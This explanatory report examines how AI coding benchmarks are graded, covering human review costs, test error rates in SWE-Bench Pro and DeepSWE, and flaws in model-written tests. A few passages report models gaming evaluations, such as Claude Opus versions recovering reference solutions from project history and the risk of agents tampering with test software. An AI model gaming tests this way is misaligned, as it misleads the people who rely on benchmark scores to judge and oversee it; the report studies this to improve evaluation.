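Oliva and colleagues also labeled tasks themselves, with seven software engineering researchers applying OpenAI's scales to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection. Two reviewers labeled each task. The work took 882 hours over seven weeks, or about 32 minutes per review. A typical review took 20 to 40 minutes, but a reviewer who moved to an unfamiliar project often needed up to two hours to learn it first.

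They estimate that manual labelling costs around $100,000 per 1,000 tasks, but don't show how they arrived at that figure. If a task takes 80 minutes of reviewers' time in total, as they estimate for Verified, $100 per task comes to $75 an hour, a plausible rate for professional developers. At that price, reviewing all 1,699 tasks would have cost about $170,000. Because OpenAI discarded most of them, that comes to $340 for each of the 500 it kept.

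OpenAI later paid for two more rounds of checking. At least six engineers reviewed each task in its audit of Verified, and five reviewed each task in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The last two rows of this table assume that each of those reviews also took 27 minutes.

| Work | Tasks | Reviews | Hours of reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, creating Verified | 1,699 | 5,097 | 2,265 (estimate by Oliva and colleagues) |
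| Oliva and colleagues, labelling SWE-Gym | 840 | 1,680 | 882 (their own count) |
| OpenAI, auditing Verified | 138 | at least 828 | at least 370 (assumed) |
| OpenAI, auditing SWE-Bench Pro | 286 | 1,430 | 640 (assumed) |

The assumed figures are probably too low. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks than Verified, and in both audits people also spent time rechecking flaws or resolving disagreements.

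### Settling disagreements

Reviewers often disagree about whether a test is fair. Oliva and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. They treat anything below 0.67 as unreliable. OpenAI's reviewers scored 0.41 on the fairness of the tests and less than 0.25 on the clarity of the issues. Oliva's team scored lower on the tests, with weekly scores between roughly 0 and 0.39.

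Knowing the project seems to help reviewers agree about tests. The team agreed most in its first week, when many tasks came from pydantic, a project it had already discussed at length. It agreed least in the week it reached SQLGlot, which it knew poorly. Oliva and colleagues conclude that large-scale checking is impractical without developers who work on each project. All their reviewers also reported burnout.

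One remedy is a moderator who decides the disputed cases. Oliva and colleagues estimate that this adds 25% to the labour, which would have raised their total from 882 hours to about 1,100. OpenAI's rule for Verified, which counted the harshest of the three scores, needs no extra hours but discards more sound tasks. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one sound task in five, independently of the others, a single reviewer would discard 20% of the sound tasks, and three reviewers under OpenAI's rule would discard 49%. OpenAI accepted losing sound tasks so that it could be more confident in those that remained.

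### What the checking bought

OpenAI's best score with GPT-4o was 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they would if the reviewers had removed tasks that no model could fairly pass.

One such task came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had reported that the library ignored a parameter named `copy`. The test required a warning with specific wording, including the version numbers for the parameter's deprecation and removal. The developers had settled on that wording in a discussion that the model never sees.

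Reviewers rated tests only on whether they might reject valid solutions. They had no scale for tests that accept wrong solutions, though they could mention them in a text box for other problems. Most of the money therefore went into reducing false rejections, so it isn't surprising that later studies found many wrong patches passing Verified's tests. Aggarwal and Hu found that many overspecified tests remained as well.

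Language models can now do some of this checking. Oliva and colleagues built a tool, also called SPICE, that labels 1,000 tasks for $5.10 by their main estimate. Elsewhere they give an upper limit of $0.51 per task, or $510 per 1,000, which is still about 200 times cheaper than paying people. The tool was not very accurate at judging tests. With the best of the models they tried in 2025, its labels matched the majority of OpenAI's reviewers 68.5% of the time, and when people examined a sample of its labels, they accepted 60%.

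Newer models do better. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's engineers agreed with the agents about the type of flaw in 74% of cases, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict on the 286 flagged tasks. Paying five engineers to recheck a task that a model has already flagged therefore seems to add little. Their time might be better spent on the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

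### Paying people to write new tests

Prices for writing tests are harder to find. SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark, contains over 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the coding jobs have end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole application rather than one function, and experienced engineers verified these tests three times. Clients paid more than $1 million in total for the jobs, or about $700 each on average, but that covers the software work and not the tests.

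DeepSWE, which the data company Datacurve released on 26 May 2026, has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, notes that its authors wrote every task from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. A model therefore can't have learned the answer from a project's public history. People also wrote the tests, which check what the program does rather than how its author built it.

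Datacurve finds its task writers through Shipped, a platform where programmers create challenges and compete for bounties. James Shi, a founding engineer at Datacurve, says in his talk *DeepSWE* (2026) that many of them maintain or regularly contribute to the projects their tasks concern. They therefore have the knowledge that Oliva's team lacked. Each must invent a realistic task, solve it and write the tests, which is far more work than reviewing a task. Datacurve reports that its reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro. Writing a task must cost much more than the $100 estimated for checking one, but neither Datacurve's bounties nor SWE-Lancer's payouts give a price for the tests alone.

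Shi's talk gives an example of testing observable behaviour. The task asks for a function `runHook` that runs a user-supplied function, whether that function finishes immediately or after a delay. One test supplies a function that finishes immediately. Another supplies one that waits 10 milliseconds, and checks that `runHook` does not return too early. The programmer can name internal functions anything, so a correct solution can't fail for lacking a particular name, as solutions to the Pylint task did without `get_annotation`.

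With this approach, a task description must name anything that the tests call, which limits how short it can be. Shi says DeepSWE's descriptions still sometimes hint at a method so that agents can make progress. Even so, they are about half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. Datacurve is considering adding a language model judge, which could accept a wider range of solutions and allow shorter descriptions.

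### Datacurve's comparison with SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve tested whether its tests were more accurate. VentureBeat describes the procedure:

1. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from DeepSWE and 30 from SWE-Bench Pro.
2. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how long it may reason.
3. A language model judged whether each patch solved the task.
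4. Datacurve compared the judge's verdicts with the results of the tests.

The full design would produce 900 attempts per benchmark. Noqta, a technology company's blog, puts the actual numbers at 789 for SWE-Bench Pro and 735 for DeepSWE. With the judge as the standard of truth, the error rates were:

| Benchmark | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24.0% |
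| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

With these rates, the factor 1 − r − a from the score formula is 0.675 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.986 for DeepSWE, so a true gap of 40 points would appear as 27 points on SWE-Bench Pro and about 39 on DeepSWE.

Scores spread out more on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro. Noqta reports a gap between the worst and best models of about 30 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 70 on DeepSWE. Dividing each gap by its factor to correct for grading errors gives true gaps of about 44 and 71 points, which differ by 27 points instead of 40. By these figures, grading errors explain about a third of the 40-point difference.

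Harder tasks probably explain much of the rest. Machine Herald (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and solved none of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. Correcting the 39% with Datacurve's rates gives a true success rate of about 45%, so better grading of the same work would not have brought the score down to zero.

These calculations use the usual reading, in which 24% of correct programs fail and 8.5% of wrong programs pass, so the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%. Noqta seems to read both percentages as shares of all attempts, since it concludes that about a third of all attempts received the wrong grade, and the two add up to 32.5%. If Noqta's reading is right, the factor for SWE-Bench Pro is below 0.4 whatever share of the attempts was correct. A measured spread of 30 points would then correspond to a true spread of at least 77 points, and grading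 errors could explain the whole contrast.

The rates also can't hold for every model across all of SWE-Bench Pro. A model can't score above 76% if the tests reject 24% of its correct programs, yet the best score on the public tasks has reached 80.3%. One possible reason is that the 30 sampled tasks had unusually strict tests. If 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, a random sample of 30 would contain nine broken ones on average but could easily contain five or thirteen.

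Another possible reason is that some models copied the developers' solution, which passes even an overspecified test. Shi says Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 tried to recover that solution from a project's version history in 25% and 18%, respectively, of the attempts Datacurve examined. It is unclear how often they succeeded.

### Objections and repairs

Datacurve sells training data for coding models, and its audit rated its own benchmark, DeepSWE, far above a competitor's, SWE-Bench Pro. An anonymous commenter on Hacker News suggested that the company had released DeepSWE to "sell data for them to hillclimb", that is, to give AI companies a score that they would pay to improve. OpenAI, which had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, reached a similar conclusion about it, but DeepSWE's very low error rates have no comparable support.

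The 0.3% and 1.1% figures also rest on very few cases, about two and eight of the 735 attempts, or fewer if the percentages refer only to wrong or only to correct programs. The number of tasks matters even more than the number of attempts, because one bad test can affect all 30 attempts at its task.

Five days after the release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, reported running every reference solution against its own tests. All 113 failed at first because the setup lacked a software component. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when rerun individually. The cause could have been a broken task, a flaky test, or a change in other software the task relies on. Datacurve's audit could easily have missed these four, since a random sample of 30 tasks would miss them all about 29% of the time. Kim's check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, about a hundredth of the estimated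 price of having people review one task.

A commenter on Hacker News found another suspicious task, which every model had failed on all four attempts. GPT's solution passed the tests it wrote for itself, but the official tests apparently could not connect to a web browser, a problem unrelated to the quality of the code. The same problem appeared in an attempt by Claude Opus.

Datacurve revised the benchmark in June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the company removed flaky tests from some tasks and fixed problems caused by changes in other software, two of Kim's three possible causes. The tests now run in a fresh environment that receives only the changes the agent submitted, so an agent can't pass by tampering with the test software. Datacurve also removed all later versions of each project from the agent's copy. It searched the original projects for anything resembling a solution to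 its tasks and found nothing, so it believes no model had copied an answer from there.

Datacurve then reran ten configurations. The order at the top stayed the same, and scores moved by about three points on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed most, rising from 28% to 37% and overtaking Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 32% to 30%. Scores always vary somewhat between runs, but Datacurve gives a margin of only two points for Gemini's new result, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. The repairs probably affected some models' scores.

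Using a language model as the standard of truth is a harder problem to fix. According to a note accompanying Shi's talk, Datacurve's later technical report describes the results as disagreements between the tests and the judge, not as true error rates. The judge didn't often disagree with DeepSWE's tests, so its random mistakes probably don't fully explain the high figures for SWE-Bench Pro. But the comparison can't reveal errors that the tests and the judge share. If a patch omits a requirement and neither detects the omission, it counts as a correct patch that passed.

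*Veritas* (2026), a study of graders for AI agents, found gaps in DeepSWE's tests that could hide such omissions. As part of its method, the study removed one hunk, a continuous block of changed lines, from the reference solution and reran the tests. In 36 of 106 tasks, the incomplete solution still received full marks. *Veritas* counts all 36 as confirmed defects, although a hunk could contain something the task doesn't require, such as a comment.

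A third of the tasks can have such a gap while few wrong patches pass, because a wrong patch passes only if its mistakes are all in the part that the tests don't check. But omissions are common. Shi says that in about two thirds of the Claude attempts that Datacurve examined, the model left out part of a multi-part request. In the `runHook` example, a patch might handle functions that finish at once but leave out those that finish later. Some patches like that have probably passed DeepSWE's tests, which would put the actual false acceptance rate above 0.3%.

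## Where does a language model get the result a test should expect?

DeepSWE's test writers invent each task, so they know what a correct program should do. A language model has to work that out from the material it has. *DuET* (2026) divides test writing into choosing an input and predicting the correct output, and notes that the second step remains difficult. A model that can see the program it is testing tends to copy the expected output from that program, including any mistakes. Hiding the program helps, but in the experiments below, tests written without it still missed most of the faults.

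### A bug at exactly 100

Suppose a shop's rule is that orders of 100 or more ship free, and smaller orders pay a charge of 5. Someone writes this function:

```
def shipping(total):
    if total > 100:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be `>=`, so the function is wrong only for an order of exactly 100, which it charges 5. Suppose a language model is given this code and writes a test with 100 as the input, which is a good choice because the behaviour changes there. If it works out the expected result from the code, it writes `assert shipping(100) == 5`. That test accepts the buggy function and rejects a correct one.

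Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call such a test fault-enforcing. They classify tests by running each one on a faulty version of the program and on a correct one:

| Test | Code with `>` | Code with `>=` | Verdict on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shipping(100) == 0` | fails | passes | reveals the fault |
| `shipping(100) == 5` | passes | fails | enforces the fault |
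| `shipping(150) == 0` | passes | passes | does not tell the versions apart |
| `shipping(150) == 5` | fails | fails | invalid |

A fault-enforcing test is the worst of these in a grader because every correct program fails it and programs with the same bug pass. A better model would therefore tend to score lower on the task.

### The possible sources and their errors

The line `assert shipping(100) == 5` doesn't show where the 5 came from. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies and sorts them by what a tester could cite to justify the expected result.

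- In 35 studies, the main source was a written description of the intended behaviour, such as a requirement or a comment. A model can get the right answer for 100 from the shipping rule even if the code is wrong. But descriptions leave things open, and a model that fills a gap may write an overspecified test. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of sorting records when some have equal keys. A test that expects those records in one particular order may reject a correct program.
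- In 17 studies, it was the code or its existing tests. The code invites the model to copy its bugs. Its output can also contain accidental details, and *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (2026) explicitly tells its model not to build assertions on things like memory addresses. Existing tests pass on their authors' misreadings. If a developer has already written `shipping(100) == 5`, a model that extends the suite will probably agree.
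- In another 17, it was the model's own knowledge. A model that sees only the name `shipping` might guess that free delivery starts at 50, and there would be nothing to check the guess against.
- In 5, it was a separate implementation, such as a reference solution. This gives the right answer for 100 if the reference is correct, but it also gives answers that the rule does not. The corrected function returns 5 for an order of −20, and a test that expects 5 would fail a program that rejects negative orders. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) warns about such inputs, which lie outside what the description covers.

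The other nine studies relied on criteria that a person supplied or on an earlier version of the program. Mughal and Bilal prefer sources that somebody can inspect independently, but they argue for this preference without measuring its effect. They add that a bad description can be less trustworthy than a well-checked reference solution.

### Tests written after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how seeing faulty code first affects the tests a model writes. They tested five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) on three sets of Python exercises (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench).

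1. Each model wrote ten programs for every task.
2. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave a wrong output. They dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, then chose the hardest remaining fault for each task.
3. A model wrote tests for the faulty program in a new conversation. It saw the task description, the code, or both.
4. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

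All five models detected the most faults when given only the description. Adding the code lowered the detection rate by 13 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. Then removing the description lowered the rate by only 2 more points, a difference small enough to be chance. The models apparently made little use of the description once they had the code.

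People who use coding assistants often ask for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests. Konstantinou and colleagues simulated this by placing a faulty program in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer. The tests the model then wrote detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when it wrote tests from the description in a new conversation.

Prompting the models to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their own tests afterwards did not solve the problem. With each method, the average detection rate stayed at least 13 points below that of tests written from the description alone. On MBPP, even tests written from deliberately vague descriptions did 11 to 14 points better than tests written from the full description and the code.

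Tests written from the description alone probably detected more faults because their expected results were right more often, although the study did not check those results directly. The number of tests does not explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the description alone and 7,789 when it checked its own work, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Line coverage was similar, and tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others, so their inputs were no better.

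Even at the better rate, 25%, the tests missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard faults, and models had written the faulty programs from the same descriptions used for the tests, so a model could misread a description the same way in the test as in the program.

### Replacing the code with a description

Much real code has no good description. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tried having a model write one. They took 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs that pairs each faulty version with the developers' fix, and tested 11 models, some both with and without extended reasoning.

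The study first measured how much the bugs misled the models. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests were fault-enforcing and 2.98% revealed the bug. When they saw the fixed code, 0.46% were fault-enforcing and 8.51% revealed the bug. Most of the other tests gave the same result on both versions, because a bug usually affects only a few inputs.

One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, should check whether two pieces of text have the same contents, even if Java stores them as different types of object. The buggy version returned false when it compared the string "abc" with a `StringBuilder` that also contained "abc". A model given this code wrote a test that expected false.

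Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the bug changed the probability a model assigned to a test. They used open models to calculate the probability of finished tests written by models from other developers. With DeepSeek-V3, fault-enforcing tests had an average log-probability of −1.21 per token (a word or part of a word) after the buggy code and −1.31 after the fixed code, so each token was on average about 10% more probable after the buggy code. Tests that revealed the bug were less probable after the buggy code (−1.30) than after the fixed code (−1.23).

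The models with the largest share of bug-revealing tests when they saw fixed code also tended to have the largest share of fault-enforcing tests when they saw buggy code (correlation 0.72). A model that bases its tests closely on the code it sees will also copy that code's mistakes into the tests. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different error rates.

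The remedy has two steps. A model reads the buggy code and writes a docstring, a short description of what the method should do. Then a model writes tests from the docstring without seeing the body of the method. In a stronger version, the first step also asks the model to look for logical mistakes and missing checks, and to describe the method as it would work without them. The table gives averages per model:

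| What the model saw when it wrote the tests | Fault-enforcing tests | Bug-revealing tests | Bugs found in 318 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Buggy code and docstring | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Docstring only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Docstring only, written after a search for mistakes | 87 | 230 | 87 |
| Neither | 64 | 95 | 55 |

Adding a docstring while leaving the code in view helped very little. Zhao and colleagues also asked models to look for mistakes and write tests in a single step, with the code still visible. The models produced 138 bug-revealing tests but 174 fault-enforcing ones, which was more fault-enforcing tests than they wrote when shown the buggy code and not asked to look for mistakes. Hiding the code without supplying a docstring also worked poorly. Although the models still saw the method's name and the surrounding class, 43% of their tests failed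 on both versions.

The best approach found bugs in 27% of the methods, compared with 14% when the model worked from the buggy code. It produced 230 bug-revealing tests per model, fewer than the 304 that models wrote when they saw the fixed code. The two percentages are close to the 25% and 14% that Konstantinou and colleagues found, although the studies used different languages, models and faults.

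Two people read the docstrings that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus wrote for the 318 buggy methods to see where the approach failed. Gemini's docstrings described the correct behaviour for 198 methods and the buggy behaviour for 48, compared with 151 and 66 for Qwen's. Only 80 of Gemini's 198 correct docstrings led to a test that revealed the bug, since the model also had to choose an input that triggered the bug and write a test that ran.

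Tests written from docstrings failed on correct code about as often as tests written from the code itself (39% compared with 37%). A benchmark that used these tests without checking them would reject many correct programs.

### Keeping only the tests that pass

Many test-writing tools run each new test on the current code, then repair or discard it if it fails. This removes wrong tests when the code is correct, but when the code is faulty, it removes the tests that would have revealed the fault. With the shipping function, such a tool would discard `shipping(100) == 0` and keep `shipping(100) == 5`.

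Charoosaei and colleagues studied the effect on 145 past pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They put artificial faults into the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but another test could detect. They gave a model the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the differences between the two. The model had up to six turns to write a test that passed on the faulty code and covered the changed lines.

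Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Existing tools would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault, because those tests failed on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept them to count them.

After several later changes to the projects, 83–91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. This could affect benchmarks that take their tests from real projects. A test that enforces an old bug unrelated to the task would pass both before and after the developer's fix, so SWE-bench would keep it as a regression test. A model that also corrected the old bug would then fail the task.

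### Rewriting the expected results

If a test has good inputs but the wrong expected results, one can keep the inputs and replace the results. Hamidi and colleagues, whose generated tests triggered about a third of the faults but detected only 1–2%, tried this. They selected tests that triggered a fault, hid the faulty code from a model, and asked it to work out the expected result from the task description. If a new test crashed, the model could repair it up to five times.

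Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average in suites assembled to reach a high mutation score. GPT-5-mini had the largest gain, from 1% to 28.6% on BigCodeBench. Its original tests had triggered 77% of the faults there, so most of the triggered faults still went undetected. Detection stayed below 10% for many other combinations of model and benchmark.

Detection did not change in suites assembled for line or branch coverage. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the inputs staying the same, which is puzzling because the inputs stayed the same in the other suites too, and a better expected result should help in either case. The overall gain is therefore uncertain. Their conclusion that people still need to check the expected results is easier to accept, because the model was usually wrong even with both the description and an input that exposed the fault.

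### Weak and missing assertions

A model can also write a test that doesn't specify the exact result. For example, `assert shipping(100) is not None` passes whether the function returns 0 or 5. Such an assertion rarely rejects a correct program, but it also accepts wrong ones.

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, looked for weak tests in 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. They combined each pull request's changes to a test file into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches, and searched the added lines for assertions. A patch counted as weak if it had no assertions or only made checks such as whether a value existed or whether the program had called a certain function. It counted as strong if, among other things, it compared a value with an expected one or checked for a particular error. By this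 measure, 80.2% of the patches were weak.

That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they were, because a patch may add a few lines to a file that already has good assertions. In newly created files, where this problem does not arise, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects one agent as it was in 2025. Banik and colleagues also count a bare true-or-false check as weak, although `assertTrue(valid_date("04-01-2025"))` checks everything that the date function returns. But `shipping(100) == 5` would count as strong, because the search cannot check whether an expected value is right.

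The study has no human-written tests for comparison, and other studies suggest that people leave out assertions too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java projects. Within the same project, the odds that a new test contained an oracle were 1.71 times as high in pull requests that involved an agent as in those from people alone. Developers had also worked on the agents' pull requests, so the difference can't be attributed to the agents alone. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found a median of two assertions in AI-written tests and one in human-written tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), people's assertions were expected to be clearly stronger than agents', but the study did not find that gap.

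Agents seem to write a different kind of test for their own use. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the tests agents write while solving a task contain more print statements than assertions. An agent can use a printed value to decide what to do next, but a test used for grading has to pass or fail.

Weak or missing assertions are also a common complaint in research on generated oracles. Mughal and Bilal found reports of them in 38 of the 83 studies they reviewed, compared with 11 for assertions so strict that they reject correct behaviour. Researchers may look for weak assertions more often, so these counts don't prove that weak assertions are more common.

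Only 13 of the 83 studies injected faults to see whether the oracle caught them, while 52 compared the oracle with one already known to be correct. That comparison can mislead, because a correct test can still miss bugs. If the known test is `shipping(150) == 0`, a model that reproduces it exactly gets full marks even though the test misses the bug at 100. Changing `>=` to `>` in the correct function and running the test again would expose the weakness, because the test would still pass.

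## Why do generated tests give unstable verdicts?

A grader should give the same program the same verdict every time. Generated tests can fail to do this for several reasons. A test may be flaky, meaning its result changes between runs. A model may write a different suite each time it gets the same prompt. Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour may also change which tests a model writes for it, or which tests the program passes. In the best measurements so far, few generated tests are flaky, but the suites vary much more.

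### How small risks add up

Most graders require every test to pass, so one accidental failure is enough to reject a correct program. Suppose a suite has n tests, and each fails by accident with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that a correct program fails is then:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each test independently has a 0.1% chance of failing a correct program by accident, a suite of 50 tests rejects a correct program about 5% of the time, and a suite of 770 tests does so about 54% of the time. Fifty is close to SWE-bench's median number of regression tests, and 770 is the median suite size in the benchmark described in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). That benchmark drops tests that don't pass consistently on the original program. For a suite of 770 tests to reject only 1% of correct programs by accident, each test could fail by accident only about once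 in 77,000 runs.

These accidents raise the false rejection rate, r, in the score formula. A model with a true success rate of 90% would lose about 4 points with the smaller suite and 48 with the larger one. The accidents affect all models about equally, so they shrink the gaps between scores more than they change the models' ranking.

A wrong program rarely passes by chance, because every test that should fail would have to pass on the same run, but it does seem to happen. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran a Python patch that SWE-Bench Pro had rejected, and it passed once and failed every other time.

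### Flaky tests for four databases

In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated tests are flaky. They gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, existing test files from four database systems and asked for additional tests. They ran every test 30 times in isolated containers and called it flaky if it passed in some runs and failed in others. For the generated tests, the table gives the number of flaky tests beside the number that passed.

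| Database | Existing tests | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 5 of 1,678 (0.30%) | 6 of 1,773 (0.34%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 1 of 550 (0.18%) | 4 of 560 (0.71%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 42 of 57,591 (0.07%) | 47 of 100,794 (0.05%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 4 of 126,774 (under 0.01%) | 6 of 52,276 (0.01%) |

The generated tests were flakier than the existing ones in most of these comparisons, but GPT-4o's tests for MySQL were less flaky, and several counts are very small. The rates are the share of tests that are flaky, whereas p in the formula is the chance that a test fails on a given run. If the flaky SAP HANA tests failed half the time, p would be around 0.15%, so the 0.1% used in the calculation is plausible for unfiltered tests.

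Of the 115 flaky generated tests, 72 relied on a row order that the database doesn't guarantee. One DuckDB test combined two queries with a command that removes duplicate rows and may return the rest in any order. The test expected one order, so it failed whenever the rows came back in reverse. A programmer would have added an `ORDER BY` clause to set the order.

Another 12 tests left behind state that affected the next run. Nine of these came from a single SAP HANA file, where the models reused a function that increases a counter and never resets it. Nine more tests depended on the timing of parallel threads, five on files, four on random numbers and two on the clock. One of the random-number tests generated 10,000 numbers between −500 and 500 and passed only if a measure of their spread was exactly 250.

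The SAP HANA counter shows that a model can copy flakiness from the tests it is given. To measure this, Berndt's team added a check that fails at random half the time to every existing C++ test and asked for new tests again. GPT-4o copied the check into 69% of its new SAP HANA tests and 42% of its new MySQL tests. Mistral Large copied it into 78% and 58%. In almost every file, the models copied it into either all of the new tests or none.

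That clustering matters because the accumulation formula assumes that tests fail independently. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks with 50 tests each, and ten of the 5,000 tests fail half the time, which makes the average risk 0.1%. If those ten tests are in ten different tasks, a model that solves everything loses about five tasks per evaluation. If they are all in one task, the model loses only that task, but it does so in almost every evaluation, so anyone reading the results would probably think the task was hard.

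### Counting suspicious code is not counting flaky tests

*Beyond Test Presence* gives a flakiness figure of 0.41 for agent-written tests and 0.30 for human-written ones. Each figure is the average count, per test file, of calls that often cause trouble, such as `time.sleep`, `random.random`, `datetime.now` and `open`. A program searched for these calls in 24,941 human-written Python test files and a random sample of the same number of agent-written ones, without running the tests. The paper describes a further stage in which the researchers would run 1,000 suspicious tests from each group 100 times, but it gives no results for it.

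Random numbers and the system clock account for most of the difference, appearing in 5.2% of the agents' files and 3.1% of the human ones. File access appeared in 4.4% of the agents' files and 3.5% of the human ones. People used fixed waits slightly more often than agents (1.9% against 1.4%). The agents' files may also contain more test code, since the program recognised assertions in 16% of them and 7% of the human files.

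A list of suspicious calls doesn't reliably identify flaky tests. A test can open a temporary file thousands of times without trouble, while the DuckDB test with the missing `ORDER BY` contains none of the calls on the list. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* that test code alone often lacks the information needed to tell whether a test is flaky. They rebuilt two published detectors, and on projects that the detectors had not seen in training, neither did better than giving every test the same label. Detectors did find nearly all the flaky tests in a collection limited to types that are usually visible in the code. But when the team examined 86 flaky tests of whole applications, they could identify the cause from the code and run logs for only 42%.

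Asking a language model to judge the code adds another source of variation. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), models changed up to a quarter of their labels when given the same request again.

### How stable are project tests?

Ding's team also reran 1,929 gradings from SWE-bench Verified, which uses project tests. The patches came from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses test scores to help choose which versions to build on. The team ran each patch's tests six times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of one processor.

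Only two of the 1,929 gradings gave mixed results, both on the same task. If each patch had faced 50 tests that each failed by accident 0.1% of the time, about one correct patch in seven would have given mixed results within the first three runs. The real tests were evidently much more stable.

Another 23 gradings disagreed with the archived verdict in all six runs. Seven followed a change in the benchmark's list of required tests. Nine came from tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated containers couldn't reach. The last seven had no clear cause and did not recur on a second machine. When the researchers used rebuilt software environments, 16 verdicts changed. None of this altered which version of the agent came first, but the winner had solved 100 tasks and the runner-up 87. Ding and colleagues therefore caution that the result doesn't show whether rankings would hold when scores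 are closer.

Agents vary far more than this from run to run. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), two runs of the same agent on SWE-Bench Pro had the same outcome on only 80–88% of tasks, depending on the model. When a benchmark's project tests are as stable as Verified's, rerunning the agent is more informative than rerunning the tests.

### Different suites from the same prompt

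A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually draws one at random, so small early differences can lead to different tests. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. *Large Language Models are Few-shot Testers* (2022) set it to 0.7 to get several distinct tests from one prompt.

At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but its output can still change. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), one reason is that graphics processors carry out many calculations at once, which can cause small differences between runs. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote tests five times at temperature zero, and the results were similar but no two were identical.

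Such differences can be harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the same code at temperature zero, and all of them were correct. But differences between test suites can change the verdict, as with the shipping function from the previous section. A suite that tests an order of exactly 100 and expects free delivery catches the `>` bug, while a suite from the same prompt that tests only 50 and 150 misses it.

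Averages hide much of this variation. Suppose 100 wrong submissions each contain one such bug, and a newly generated suite has a 60% chance of catching each one. If the suites were generated twice, the two sets would disagree about 48 of the 100 submissions on average. Most of these disagreements would cancel out in the totals, so the number of bugs caught would typically differ by only about seven, or 1.4 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark.

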